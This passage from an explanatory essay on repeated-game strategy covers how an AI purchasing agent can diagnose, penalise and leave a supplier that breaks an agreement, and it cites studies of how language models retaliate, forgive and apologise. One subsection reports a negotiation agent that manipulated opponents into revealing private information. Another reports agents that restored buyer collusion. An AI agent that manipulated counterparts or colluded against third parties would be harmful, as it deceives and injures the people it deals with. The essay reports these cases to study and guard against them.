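| **Bad intent** | The supplier packed cheaper tomatoes to save money | Errors always favour the supplier and cluster in boxes that nobody checks |
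| **Error** | A packer mislabelled a crate | Errors go both ways, and other customers got the same crate |
| **Ambiguous agreement** | The two sides grade tomatoes by different standards | Both hold the same signed text, and each has a reasonable reading of it |
| **Instruction from the other user** | The supplier's owner told the agent to promise first grade and ship whatever was in stock | The agent cites a company rule, or a person at the company confirms it |
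| **Changed model** | A new model treats substitutes as routine | The trouble starts on the date of an update and affects many customers |
| **Manipulation by a third party** | A rival told the supplier's agent that the household accepts second grade | The supplier's log contains a message that the household's key did not sign |
| **One's own misreading** | The household's agent misjudged the photo | A person, or a different model, reaches another verdict |

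The agent should first consider whether it misread something, because that is the easiest explanation to check. Next it should compare its signed copy of the terms with the supplier's. If the copies differ, one side has made a mistake or someone has altered the text. If they match, the agent should ask for the supplier's account before it sends the photo, so that the supplier can't fit its account to the evidence.

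The direction of past errors is often the best evidence of intent. If honest errors favour each side equally often, the chance that five in a row all favour the supplier is 1 in 32. This test works only if the log also includes errors that favour the buyer, such as a delivery with extra courgettes.

Some violations happen because an agent failed its own user. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. If the buyer had refused to pay, the seller would have seen a broken promise, even though nobody on the buyer's side had tried to deceive anyone.

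The cause matters more for predicting whether next week's box will have the same problem than for deciding who should pay, since the supplier's company is responsible for its agent's mistakes. An ambiguous agreement will keep causing the same dispute until someone rewrites it, whereas a labelling mistake may never happen again.

### Evidence that agents manipulate each other

Manipulation, which that table lists, has happened in practice. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro's paper on the 180,000 negotiations in the MIT competition, gives more detail about the agent that got its opponents to reveal private information. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people would probably have recognised such a request as inappropriate.

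The victims gave the information away, but opposing agents' ratings of their dealings put this agent in the bottom 12% of the field. Because the competition also counted those ratings, the tactic lowered its overall rank. A purchasing agent could therefore add a short rating of each conversation to its log. A sudden drop in ratings would give a person reason to read the messages, even if the agent can't say what went wrong.

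The competition is limited as evidence about long relationships because every negotiation was a single encounter. A person designed the manipulative agent, so its behaviour shows what people may tell their agents to do, but is little evidence of what agents do unprompted. *Advancing AI Negotiations* did not test such tactics systematically, and models newer than those of early 2025 may resist them better. Still, a household that finds its agent has made an odd concession should suspect manipulation as well as bad judgement.

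### How likely is it that the supplier is an exploiter?

Suppose the company that provides the purchasing agent knows from its records that one in ten new suppliers is an exploiter. Exploiters commit a violation in half of their dealings, while honest suppliers commit one by accident in 5% of theirs.

Of 1,000 new suppliers, 100 are exploiters and 900 are honest. In the first dealing, 50 exploiters and 45 honest suppliers commit a violation. If the household knows only that its supplier is one of these 95, the chance that it is an exploiter is 50/95, or 0.53.

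Now suppose the first five dealings are clean. Only about 3 of the 100 exploiters get that far, compared with 696 of the 900 honest suppliers. In the sixth dealing, about 1.6 of those exploiters and 35 of those honest suppliers commit a violation, so the chance that a violator is an exploiter is now only 0.04.

| Clean dealings before the violation | Chance that the supplier is an exploiter |
|---|---|
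| **0** | 0.53 |
| **1** | 0.37 |
| **2** | 0.24 |
| **3** | 0.14 |
| **5** | 0.04 |

If the box after that is bad too, the chance rises from 0.04 to 0.31, and a third bad box in a row raises it to 0.82. Each violation multiplies the odds of an exploiter by 10 (50% divided by 5%), while each clean dealing multiplies them by about 0.53 (50% divided by 95%), so one violation cancels between three and four clean dealings. That is close to the imbalance in Pant and Yu's model, but here it follows from the assumed violation rates and would change with them.

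After five good boxes and one bad one, the Beta model gives a 0.75 chance that the next box will be good, while this calculation gives 0.93. The Beta model uses no prior information about suppliers, but this calculation assumes from the start that nine in ten are honest and rarely make mistakes. If that assumption is accurate, 0.93 is the better estimate.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the starting figures. If honest suppliers have accidents in 15% of dealings, a violation in the first dealing gives a probability of 0.27, rather than 0.53, that the supplier is an exploiter. If instead only one supplier in 50 is an exploiter, the probability is 0.17. The household's provider should therefore measure these rates across many households and update them.

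The household can use other evidence in the same way. In week 6 the supplier's agent admitted the error before anyone complained. Suppose honest suppliers do this after 60% of their violations and exploiters after 10%. Among suppliers that commit a violation in the first dealing, 5 of the 50 exploiters and 27 of the 45 honest suppliers would admit it, so an admission lowers the chance that the supplier is an exploiter from 0.53 to 0.16. But exploiters can easily imitate this, and once they admit violations as often as honest suppliers do, an admission no longer helps the household tell the two apart.

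### The exploiter who waits

All of this assumes exploiters cheat at the same rate from the first day. For the reasons given in the section on identity, a patient exploiter behaves well while orders are small and cheats when an order is large enough to make it worthwhile.

Suppose all 100 exploiters wait to cheat until an order like the wedding catering. After five clean boxes, all 100 remain, along with the 696 honest suppliers that have had no accident. The chance that the household's supplier is an exploiter is now 100/796, or 0.13, up from 0.10 at the start. The clean record makes the supplier slightly more suspect, because honest suppliers sometimes have accidents and patient exploiters take care to avoid them. Just before the most expensive order of the year, an agent that assumes a constant rate of cheating would put the chance at 0.004, about 28 times too low.

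If only half of the exploiters are patient, five clean boxes lower the chance to 0.07, and more small boxes will not lower it further.

The log records the money at risk, which the agent should use to keep separate counts for orders of different sizes. It should treat the first order of a new size almost like a first order from a stranger. In week 6 the household has had five good dealings and one bad one across all sizes, which gives an estimate of 0.75. At full size it has had one good and one bad, which gives 0.5. It has no record for an order as large as the wedding, and an estimate based on vegetable boxes cannot replace terms that limit what the supplier could take.

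The size of the gain is also evidence. Sending second-grade tomatoes might save the supplier $2, while a supplier that had waited five weeks to cheat would probably have kept the $24 and sent nothing. The supplier could be testing whether anyone checks, but the small gain, the early admission and the extra courgettes together make a mislabelled crate the better explanation.

### Why innocent suppliers sometimes have to bear a penalty

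The household may need to respond to the tomatoes even if it is nearly sure that the supplier is honest. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) explains why, using a model of firms that agree to restrict output but see only the market price. A low price can mean that a member has secretly sold more than its share, or that demand is weak. The firms respond to any price below a certain level with a period of fierce competition. Nobody in the model cheats, so every price war punishes innocent firms. But if the firms let low prices pass, each would gain by cheating.

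In this situation, which economists call *imperfect monitoring*, each side sees only an unreliable sign of what the other did. The household is in the same position if it can't judge tomatoes exactly. Suppose first-grade tomatoes look bad 5% of the time, after a rough journey, and cheaper ones look bad half the time. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, with a discount factor of 0.9. Whenever a box looks bad, both sides defect for a fixed number of weeks and then cooperate again.

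By cheating once, the supplier gains 2 points and raises the chance of punishment from 5% to 50%. If L is what it loses when the punishment starts, cheating doesn't pay as long as

0.9 × (0.50 − 0.05) × L ≥ 2

so L has to be at least 4.9 points. Three weeks of punishment would lose the supplier 4.8 points and four weeks 6.0, so the household needs four. An honest supplier then earns 27.3 points in total, compared with 30 if nobody ever misjudged a box. It loses the difference although it has done nothing wrong, and the household loses as much by joining in.

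Better evidence allows a shorter punishment. If the household learns to recognise cheap tomatoes 90% of the time and still misjudges good ones 5% of the time, two weeks are enough, and the honest supplier's total rises to 28.4. Both sides would therefore benefit if the household spent half an hour learning to grade tomatoes.

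## Respond to a violation without ending the relationship

The household's agent has decided that a mislabelled crate probably explains the second-grade tomatoes in week 6. It still has to respond, because ignoring mistakes would leave room for cheating. But the cheaper tomatoes saved the supplier only about $2, while every good $40 box is worth $8 to each side. Stopping trade for several weeks would do more harm than the tomatoes did.

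### Five responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What the household's agent does | What speaks for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for an explanation** | Sends the signed terms and asks what happened | It is free, and the answer goes into the log | An exploiter can write a good explanation |
| **Demand repair or compensation** | Deducts an agreed credit from the $16 still due | The household recovers its loss and trade continues | The household could invent complaints |
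| **Reduce the stakes** | Orders a $20 box and pays $12 on dispatch | The supplier can take only half as much | Each side gives up $4 a week |
| **Retaliate for a limited time** | Pays only after inspection and places no advance orders until several boxes have been good | It deters cheating that a credit would not | The supplier may think it unprovoked and hit back |
| **Suspend** | Skips the next order | It stops any further harm at once | Each side gives up $8 a week |

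The agent should usually start with the mildest response, but the harm matters as much as the motive. If the box had contained celery, which could make the child ill, the agent should have suspended orders at once, even if the packer had made an honest mistake.

None of these responses involves cheating in return. In the prisoner's dilemma, the household can respond to a bad box only by claiming a false deduction, but its agent's mandate forbids false statements. Like a false deduction, an openly stated credit or a smaller order reduces the supplier's income.

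Unlike the weeks of mutual defection in the previous section, a credit wastes nothing, because it only moves money from one side to the other. Suppose, as before, that first-grade tomatoes look bad 5% of the time and cheaper ones half the time. If the supplier owes a credit of c dollars whenever the tomatoes look bad, cheating raises its expected payment by 0.45c and saves it $2. Cheating stops paying when

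0.45c ≥ 2, or c ≥ $4.44

A credit of $4.50 would cost an honest supplier about 23 cents a box on average. The two sides should agree on the amount before the first order. The household's agent should attach a photo to every claim, because the household gains $4.50 whenever it complains. Their arbiter can settle any claim the supplier disputes.

### How one mistake echoes

The best-known rule for answering a violation is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. Researchers still use it as a standard opponent for language models, as in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026). A supplier that cheats a tit-for-tat player once and then supplies honestly again gains 2 points in the first week and loses 3 in the second, so it gains nothing overall if the supplier's discount factor is at least two thirds. Tit-for-tat is milder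 than grim trigger because a single good box ends the punishment.

The trouble starts when both sides follow it and one of them makes a mistake:

| Week | Household | Supplier | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Pays in full | Packs the agreed grade | 3, 3 |
| **2** | Pays in full | Packs a cheaper grade by mistake | 0, 5 |
| **3** | Deducts | Packs the agreed grade | 5, 0 |
| **4** | Pays in full | Packs a cheaper grade | 0, 5 |
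| **5** | Deducts | Packs the agreed grade | 5, 0 |

In week 3 the household copies the supplier's mistake, in week 4 the supplier copies the household's deduction, and so on. Each averages 2.5 points, and only another mistake can break the pattern. If the household pays in full by mistake in week 5, cooperation returns. If instead the supplier packs the wrong grade that week, both sides defect until there is another mistake.

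Over a long enough time, all four combinations of actions become equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points a round. Two players who tossed coins would do exactly as well. Rarer mistakes don't raise this long-run average, but they delay the decline. If each side errs in a share e of rounds, the expected payoff in round n is

2.25 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ − (1 − 2e)²ⁿ / 4

With errors in 5% of rounds, that is 2.95 in the first round, 2.57 in the tenth and 2.37 in the twentieth. With errors in 1% of rounds, it falls to 2.57 after about a year of weekly boxes, or after about two days if the two agents deal every hour.

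### Three ways to stop the echo

*Generous tit-for-tat* answers a defection with cooperation some of the time. Let g be the chance that the household forgives. A supplier that cheats once and then returns to honest supply gains 2 points. In the following week it gets 3 points if the household forgives and 0 if it doesn't, so its average loss is 3(1 − g). Cheating does not pay if

3(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3

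A supplier that cheats every week averages 1 + 4g points. This average stays below 3 as long as g is under one half, so the limit of one third is stricter. Very patient players can therefore forgive one defection in three. At a discount factor of 0.9, the loss counts for slightly less because it comes a week later, and the limit falls to 0.26, or about one defection in four.

If cheating once gained the supplier 3 points instead of 2, the household could not safely forgive at all. Forgiving also loses points against a supplier that always cheats. At a forgiveness rate of one third, the household averages 0.67 points a week instead of 1. The agent also has to forgive at random. If it forgives every third defection, a supplier that keeps count can save its deliberate cheating for the one that will be forgiven. A language model told to forgive "about a third of the time" may well fall into a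 similar pattern, so the agent should use an ordinary random-number generator to decide.

*Contrite tit-for-tat* keeps track of who is at fault. A player that defects without cause loses its good standing, and regains it by cooperating while the other side punishes it once. After the supplier's mistake in week 2, the household deducts in week 3 and the supplier accepts the deduction. Both cooperate again in week 4, and this recovery doesn't depend on chance. Each side has lost 1 point in total.

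This works only if both sides agree on who broke the agreement. Suppose the supplier packs first-grade tomatoes, but the household's agent misreads the photo and makes a deduction it believes is justified. The supplier believes it has done nothing wrong, so it retaliates. The household takes this for a second unprovoked violation, and the echo of retaliation starts again. A record that both agents have signed makes such disagreements rarer.

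Under *win-stay lose-shift*, a player repeats its last action if it got 5 or 3 points and switches if it got 1 or 0, regardless of who was at fault. The supplier's mistake gives the household 0 and the supplier 5, so the household switches to defection and the supplier packs the cheaper grade again. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

But a supplier can cheat on purpose and follow the same path. It gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two honest weeks, but more of it comes in the first week. At the payoffs used here, a supplier that values earlier payoffs even slightly more than later ones therefore does better by cheating a win-stay lose-shift player. The rule also suits a purchasing agent badly because it repeats whatever works. If the agent deducted money by mistake and the supplier didn't retaliate, the agent would keep deducting.

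The averages below assume that both sides follow the same rule over a long time, that each carries out the wrong action in 5% of rounds, and that each sees correctly what the other did:

| Rule | Average points per round |
|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 1.15 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.25 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 2.78 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one in three** | 2.86 |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | 2.90 |

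Two players who never retaliated would average 2.95, so the best of these rules score only slightly less. The household's agent could use contrite tit-for-tat when the signed record shows clearly what happened, and sometimes forgive an apparent violation when it doesn't, as with tomatoes that only look a bit dull.

### How language models retaliate and forgive

Early models rarely cooperated after a partner had defected on them. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round. The partner went on cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so permanent defection earned the most points and was not necessarily vindictive. In *GPT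 in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), a GPT player instructed to care about fairness cooperated only about 2% of the time right after its partner had exploited it.

Later models were more varied. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a classifier to recognise four classic rules and applied it to ten-round games. Win-stay lose-shift made up 46.5% of the labels for Llama 3.1 405B, and tit-for-tat made up 29.9% of the labels for Mistral Large. These labels are rough, because ten rounds of unbroken cooperation fit three of the four rules equally well. They can also change with a model's randomness setting. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, found that one small model's play often resembled win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger at a low setting and tit-for-tat at a higher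 one.

Newer models still differ enormously in how readily they forgive, so a designer can't assume that a current model will or won't. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told pairs of agents running on the same model how an imaginary previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, let them exchange apologies and compensation, and then asked each for its next move. Among agents told they had just been exploited, those on Mistral Large 3 defected in 59 of 60 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39, Claude Opus 4.8 in 28 and GPT-5.5 in 2.

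Models can also respond by checking more. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), teams of four agents assembled a password from four puzzles. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle, and an agent that submitted a wrong password died. GPT-5.1 made 0.4 checks a game with a teammate that was always right, compared with 2.8 when it had no memory of earlier games. If the teammate had failed in the first game, it made 1.2 checks a game afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it would with a stranger.

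The timing of failures mattered more than their number. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate responsible. When the two failures were several games apart, the share was 24%, about the same as after one failure. Chen ran each of these conditions only ten times, and the teammate had nothing to gain by being wrong, so the result may not carry over to trade. If it does, a buyer's agent would check an honest supplier that had a bad fortnight more closely than one that cheated on every twentieth box.

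### An experiment that restored the wrong kind of cooperation

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes how two agents running on Gemini Pro returned to cooperation after a violation. The agents repeatedly chose how much to buy, and the price rose with their combined quantity. If each pursues its own interest, both buy 5 units and get 25 points each. The agents gradually cut back to 3.75 units each, which gave each of them 28.1 points.

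In round 6, the researchers set the second agent's quantity to 5.625, its most profitable reply to the first agent's 3.75. The first agent raised its own quantity to 5. In round 7, the researchers set the second agent's quantity to 2.5, and the first agent returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues call the reduction an apology, but it contained no words and was closer to compensation, since the second agent lost about 6 points by buying 2.5 instead of 3.75 and the first gained almost 5.

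The paper doesn't report how many times this test was run. Its sample prompt for cooperative play, written for another game, also includes an instruction to punish exploitation, so instructions may account for some of the retaliation. Still, a designer would hope to see this sequence of fast, limited retaliation and a quick return to cooperation.

When the buyers "cooperate", the sellers lose, because the price falls from 10 to 7.5 and the buyers purchase a quarter less. If the players were firms that sell, the same restraint would raise prices for customers. The second agent's concession restored collusion, but a test that counts only how often cooperation returns would score it as a success.

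### What an apology is worth

If the supplier's agent apologises for the tomatoes, the household wants to know whether next week's box will be better. In the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, whether an apology predicted cooperation depended on the model. When apologies were free, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated 96% and 99% of the time after apologising for exploiting their partner. Claude cooperated 73% of the time after such an apology and 41% when it hadn't apologised. Mistral's apologies were sometimes a bad sign. After both sides had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't. The household usually can't see which model wrote the apology, so it can't tell how to interpret the message.

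In some apologies, Claude also suggested that both sides "cooperate" by choosing the option that was actually defection. To reduce the risk of a similar misunderstanding, the household's agent should ask the supplier's agent to name the grade, quantity and delivery date it is promising.

Compensation ought to be better evidence because it costs something. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Ohtsubo and Watanabe in which people judged costlier apologies to be more sincere. In their second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. These are the results after one agent had exploited the other, which left the victim with 10 penalty points and the exploiter with none:

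| Model | Apologies with a transfer | Average transfer | Both cooperated next, with a transfer | Both cooperated next, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | One case only |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No cases |

The evidence for compensation is mixed. Gemini's figures seem to support it, since its victims cooperated reliably only when it had paid them, even though Gemini cooperated after all 30 of its apologies. The pattern was reversed with Claude, and Mistral's victims took the payment and still defected. Because the agents chose when to pay, the results don't show that payment caused the response. Each case also covered only a single step after an invented history, so it is weak evidence about partners who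 have completed fifty real deliveries.

A small payment is also weak evidence of how the supplier will handle the next box. The $4.50 credit makes up for the tomatoes, but a dishonest supplier would pay it for another chance to take the $24 that the household pays on dispatch.

A change in how the supplier works could be more informative. For example, its agent might now confirm a grade only after scanning the crate. This addresses the cause, but the household has only the supplier's word that the change was made. The household should therefore inspect the next four boxes, as it would after any other change to the supplier's agent.

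Outside verification removes most of the guesswork about whether a violation occurred. Suppose the courier photographs each crate before sealing the box, which raises the chance of catching cheaper tomatoes from 50% to 90%. The credit needed to deter cheating then falls from $4.44 to $2.35, and an honest supplier pays about 12 cents a box for false alarms instead of 23. If the photographs cost more than they save, the two sides can limit them to the first few boxes after a violation.

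An agent's statements of forgiveness are no more reliable. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-7B, a small language model, that distinguished forgiving answers from unforgiving ones. They strengthened this pattern while the model responded to eight situations, including one where a partner had apologised for a betrayal and one where a partner had cooperated twice since defecting. A second model rated the answers as more forgiving in every game.

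Steering the model toward forgiveness often made its decisions less forgiving. In one game it could send up to $100 to a partner that had kept everything the last time. With stronger steering it sent less, often around $30, and wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step. When Sun and Zhang strengthened a similar pattern for altruism and asked the model to make amends for a $100 loss it had caused, the ratings tripled but the payment rose by only half. Results from a single 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about large models, but they are enough to show that designers should judge a forgiving agent by what it does, because its tone may mislead them.

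### A response rule for the purchasing agent

The household's agent can base its response on the chance that the supplier is an exploiter, using the figures from the previous section:

| Event | Chance of an exploiter | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad tomatoes in week 6** | 0.04 | Ask for the cause, deduct the $4.50 credit, and order another $40 box |
| **Bad again in week 7** | 0.31 | Deduct the credit, order $20 boxes, and pay only after inspection |
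| **Bad again in week 8** | 0.82 | Skip the next order and refer the matter to the household |

In week 6, the agent pays $11.50 of the remaining $16 and asks the courier for a photograph of the next crate. It doesn't need to do more, because the supplier admitted the error early and gained very little from it.

After a second bad box, the chance that the supplier is honest falls to 0.69, below the 0.75 that the household needs before it pays 60% on dispatch. The threshold is the same for a $20 box as for a $40 one, because the possible gain and loss shrink together. So the agent has to change the payment terms as well as shrink the order. The supplier then bears the risk that the household won't pay, but on a $20 box it can lose only $16 of produce.

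The agent should tell the supplier's agent what the penalty is, which boxes led to it, and what will end it. Otherwise the supplier may take the smaller order for an unprovoked violation and start an echo of retaliation. The household can still keep private how closely it inspects the boxes. The penalty should end after a set number of good boxes rather than on a fixed date, so that the supplier can shorten it by sending good boxes. Three in a row would lower the chance that the supplier is an exploiter from 0.31 to about 0.06, and the agent could then return to $40 boxes on the usual terms.

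## Decide whether to leave, and how

By week 8 the supplier has sent three bad boxes in a row, and the chance that it is an exploiter has risen to 0.82. The household's agent has asked for explanations, deducted credits and cut the order to $20. It now skips an order and asks the household whether to leave. The decision is hard because the next supplier may be no better and the household would have to start again with small boxes.

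### A rule for leaving

Let p be the chance that the present supplier is an exploiter, and q the chance that a replacement is one. Let L be what the household would lose by staying with an exploiter instead of an honest supplier, and c the cost of switching. If the household stays, it expects to lose pL. If it switches, it expects to lose qL + c. It should therefore leave when

p > q + c / L

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the household earns 1 point instead of 3 in each of the first two rounds with a new partner, so it loses 4 points by switching. If its current partner is an exploiter that cheats in half of their dealings, the household loses 3 points each time, or 1.5 a week on average. If it would need six or seven weeks to get away, its total loss to the exploiter, L, is about 10. If one in ten replacements is also an exploiter, the threshold for leaving is 0.1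 + 4/10 = 0.5.

Leaving a supplier loses the household 5 points. If a supplier commits a violation in its first dealing, the chance that it is an exploiter is 0.53, which is just high enough that the household should leave. If the violation comes after five clean dealings, the chance is only 0.04, and the household should stay because staying loses 0.4 points on average. In week 8 the chance is 0.82, so staying would lose 8.2 points on average and the agent should recommend leaving.

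The first of these cases is clearer than it appears from the 0.53 threshold. After one dealing, the household has completed only one opening round and would have to play the second with either supplier. Switching therefore loses it 2 points instead of 4, which lowers the threshold to 0.3.

The rule treats the decision as final, but the household can also wait for more evidence. Suppose p is 0.53 for a supplier that has already finished the opening. The household loses 5 points on average if it leaves now and 5.3 if it stays for good. If it orders one more box and leaves only if that one is bad too, it loses about 4.9. When p is close to the threshold, one more box is usually worth ordering, preferably a small one.

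### How the threshold moves

| Situation | q | c | L | Leave if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual case** | 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 0.50 |
| **A second supplier has already finished the opening** | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| **Switching means one week without a box** | 0.1 | 7 | 10 | 0.80 |
| **Three in ten replacements are exploiters** | 0.3 | 4 | 10 | 0.70 |
| **Finding a replacement takes ten weeks** | 0.1 | 34 | 10 | 3.50 |
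| **The next violation could do ten times the harm** | 0.1 | 4 | 100 | 0.14 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so a threshold of 3.5 means no evidence would justify leaving. A household in a village with one greengrocer should protect itself through its terms instead, for example by paying only after inspection. Safer terms reduce L, which raises the threshold further. But if they also mean permanently smaller boxes, the household must add the lost trade to L.

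If the harm is serious enough, even a small chance of repetition is reason to leave. Suppose a box contains celery and the child falls ill. Then p and q should stand for the chance of another contaminated box, whether or not the supplier is honest, because a careless supplier can be more dangerous than a cheat. The threshold never falls below q, however large L is, because the household gains nothing by moving to a supplier that is just as likely to make the same mistake. The household should stop ordering while it decides whether to leave.

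Other violations justify leaving at once because they are almost impossible to commit by accident. If the supplier forges the household's signature in the shared log or sells the family's holiday dates even once, p rises close to 1.

The value of q has to come from suppliers that are looking for customers, which are worse on average than suppliers in general. Suppose that ten of 100 suppliers are exploiters, violation rates are the same as before, and every customer leaves after one bad box. Each week, 5 exploiters and 4.5 honest suppliers lose a customer on average, so more than half of the suppliers looking for customers are exploiters. With q at 0.53, the threshold is 0.93. More patient customers would make this pool even worse, because fewer honest suppliers would ever enter it. The household's provider estimates q by counting exploiters among the new suppliers that its customers actually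 meet.

### What happens when everyone can leave

A right to leave more clearly helps one household than a whole market. *Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation* observes that players can discipline a partner by leaving, but that a partner who can leave also has less to fear from retaliation.

Khodarinova and Webb study the simplest version in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*. Before each round, each of two players decides whether to continue. If either leaves, both live alone for good and get a fixed payoff z, called the *outside option*, every round. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some players cooperate until their partner defects and then leave, some always defect, and some never associate with anyone.

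If z is above 3, everyone ends up alone, because living alone pays more than cooperation. If z is below 1, the option hardly matters, since leaving a defector pays less than putting up with one. Between 1 and 3, a population of defectors is no longer stable. If relationships also last long enough, cooperation with the threat of leaving takes over. The condition is

z < 5 − 2/β

where β is the chance that the players survive to the next round. At β = 0.9 the limit is 2.78. With z at 2.5, a defector gets 5 points once and 2.5 a round afterwards, a total of 27.5, while two cooperators get 30 each.

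At β = 0.75, the same defector gets 12.5 points and a cooperator gets 12, so some defectors survive. The population settles at seven cooperators for every defector. About 77% of players are in cooperative pairs, 22% are alone after a failed partnership, and fewer than 2% are in pairs where both players defect.

For the household, the outside option might be a weekly trip to the supermarket. If that is worth 2 points, the household is better off leaving a supplier that cheats but still has a reason to keep a good one. The supplier's outside option also matters, and the household can't control it. A supplier that can sell the same box elsewhere at nearly the same profit loses little when one customer leaves.

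In most markets, people who leave a partner find a new one. In *Leave and let leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) ask whether *conditional dissociation*, which means leaving in response to a partner's conduct, can support cooperation on its own. Their players cannot retaliate within a relationship, because each one either always cooperates or always defects. A strategy specifies which of these the player does, whether it stays after its partner cooperates, and whether it stays after its partner defects, so there are eight possible strategies. Players who leave enter a pool and get a new partner at random, and successful strategies spread.

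The result depends on how long players stay in the market. In simulations with 400 players and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation almost disappeared when players stayed for fewer than eight rounds on average. When they stayed for more than 30, substantial cooperation emerged from every starting point. At 20 rounds, the population could end up in either state and sometimes moved between them. The conclusions hold even if players have to wait for a new partner. An operator that retires its agents after a few deals therefore harms the market, even if each agent behaves well while it is active.

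Defectors never vanish in this model. The second most common strategy in the cooperative state is to defect, stay with anyone who cooperates, and leave anyone who doesn't. Such a player takes 4 points from a cooperator before the cooperator leaves. Defectors do well when they are rare because they find many cooperators in the pool, but as they multiply they mostly find each other, so the two kinds of player settle into a balance. People seem to reach a similar balance. In the experiment reported in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, participants who could opt out cooperated 56% of the time over 60 rounds.

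The cooperators in this model cooperate with every new partner from the first round, so a quick theft is profitable. Russell and colleagues, among others, have shown that starting with low stakes would remove much of that profit.

### The case for leaving quickly

In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two ways of punishing a defector. Their simulated players could follow almost any rule that a simple program can express. In one set of simulations, partners stayed together until chance separated them. In the other, they could also leave. The option to leave raised cooperation by 42% on average across the benefits of cooperation and relationship lengths they tested, and did not lower it in any combination. They warn that the exact figure depends on the range they chose.

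To find out why, they compared two strategies that both start with one round of defection and then cooperate. After a betrayal, one defects for as long as the relationship lasts, and the other leaves. When cheats are very rare, staying and defecting suppresses them better, because it ties each cheat to a partner who no longer cooperates, while leaving frees the cheat to exploit somebody else. When cheats are more common, leaving works better, because cooperators stay together and the cheats looking for partners mostly meet other cheats.

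In direct competition, players who left almost always did better than players who stayed to retaliate. The exception was a population with so many cheats that a new partner would probably be another one, but both strategies were already losing there. The exit rule follows the same reasoning, since leaving is pointless when q is close to p. Leaving can hurt the household's neighbours, because its former supplier will soon be looking for another customer. Whether the household should warn them is a question about reputation.

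In these simulations the programmers supplied the rules for leaving. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, by Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, the agents discovered the rules themselves. The simulation had 1,000 agents in a network, each with about 30 neighbours. At some steps, an agent could copy a more successful neighbour's conduct. At others, two connected agents were each told whether the other was a cooperator or a defector, and each chose whether to keep the connection. If either chose to cut it, one of the two got a new neighbour at random. The agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, and are much simpler than language models.

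More than 90% of the agents soon learned to keep cooperators and leave defectors, a rule known as *Out-for-Tat*. If agents had enough chances to switch partners between changes in their behaviour, the whole population ended up cooperating, even when the payoffs strongly favoured defection.

When agents changed partners too slowly, defection spread, and some agents learned to stay with every partner, which Leung and colleagues call loyalty. Loyalty persists because an agent surrounded by defectors will probably exchange one for another, so it learns that leaving gains nothing. Staying is sensible for that agent, but it also keeps defection common, since defectors lose no partners.

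Agents can also leave their partners too quickly. When every agent followed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation appeared sooner, but it declined again if agents changed partners very often. The network broke up, and some defectors were left in isolated pairs with nobody else to deal with or learn from. Copying successful agents too readily also did harm, because defectors earn more early on, before others have had time to leave them. A provider that updates its purchasing agents every week to imitate that week's highest earner could easily make this mistake.

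Deciding whether to leave is unusually easy in both studies. Leung and colleagues' agents know for certain whether a neighbour is a defector, and no agent in the simulations by Graser and colleagues defects by accident. The household has only photographs of tomatoes to judge by, and these may not show whether the other side defected or made a mistake.

### The case for patience

If honest suppliers accidentally send a bad box 5% of the time, a household that leaves after one bad box will leave an honest supplier after 20 boxes on average. If it leaves only after two bad boxes in a row, it will stay with an honest supplier for 420 boxes on average, or about eight years. An exploiter that cheats half the time will last 6 boxes on average instead of 2, and send three bad ones instead of one. The household loses 6 more points to the exploiter, but it almost never leaves an honest supplier by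 accident.

Qu, Kurokawa and Han (2021), in *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion*, tested this kind of patience in simulations. Players in groups of five could each contribute to a common pool or keep their money, and sometimes did the wrong thing by mistake. Anyone who saw too many defections could leave, which broke up the group. Qu and colleagues then added two reasons to stay. One was an attachment to the group regardless of its record. The other was a habit of looking back one round before deciding, so a player who had been satisfied in that round would stay.

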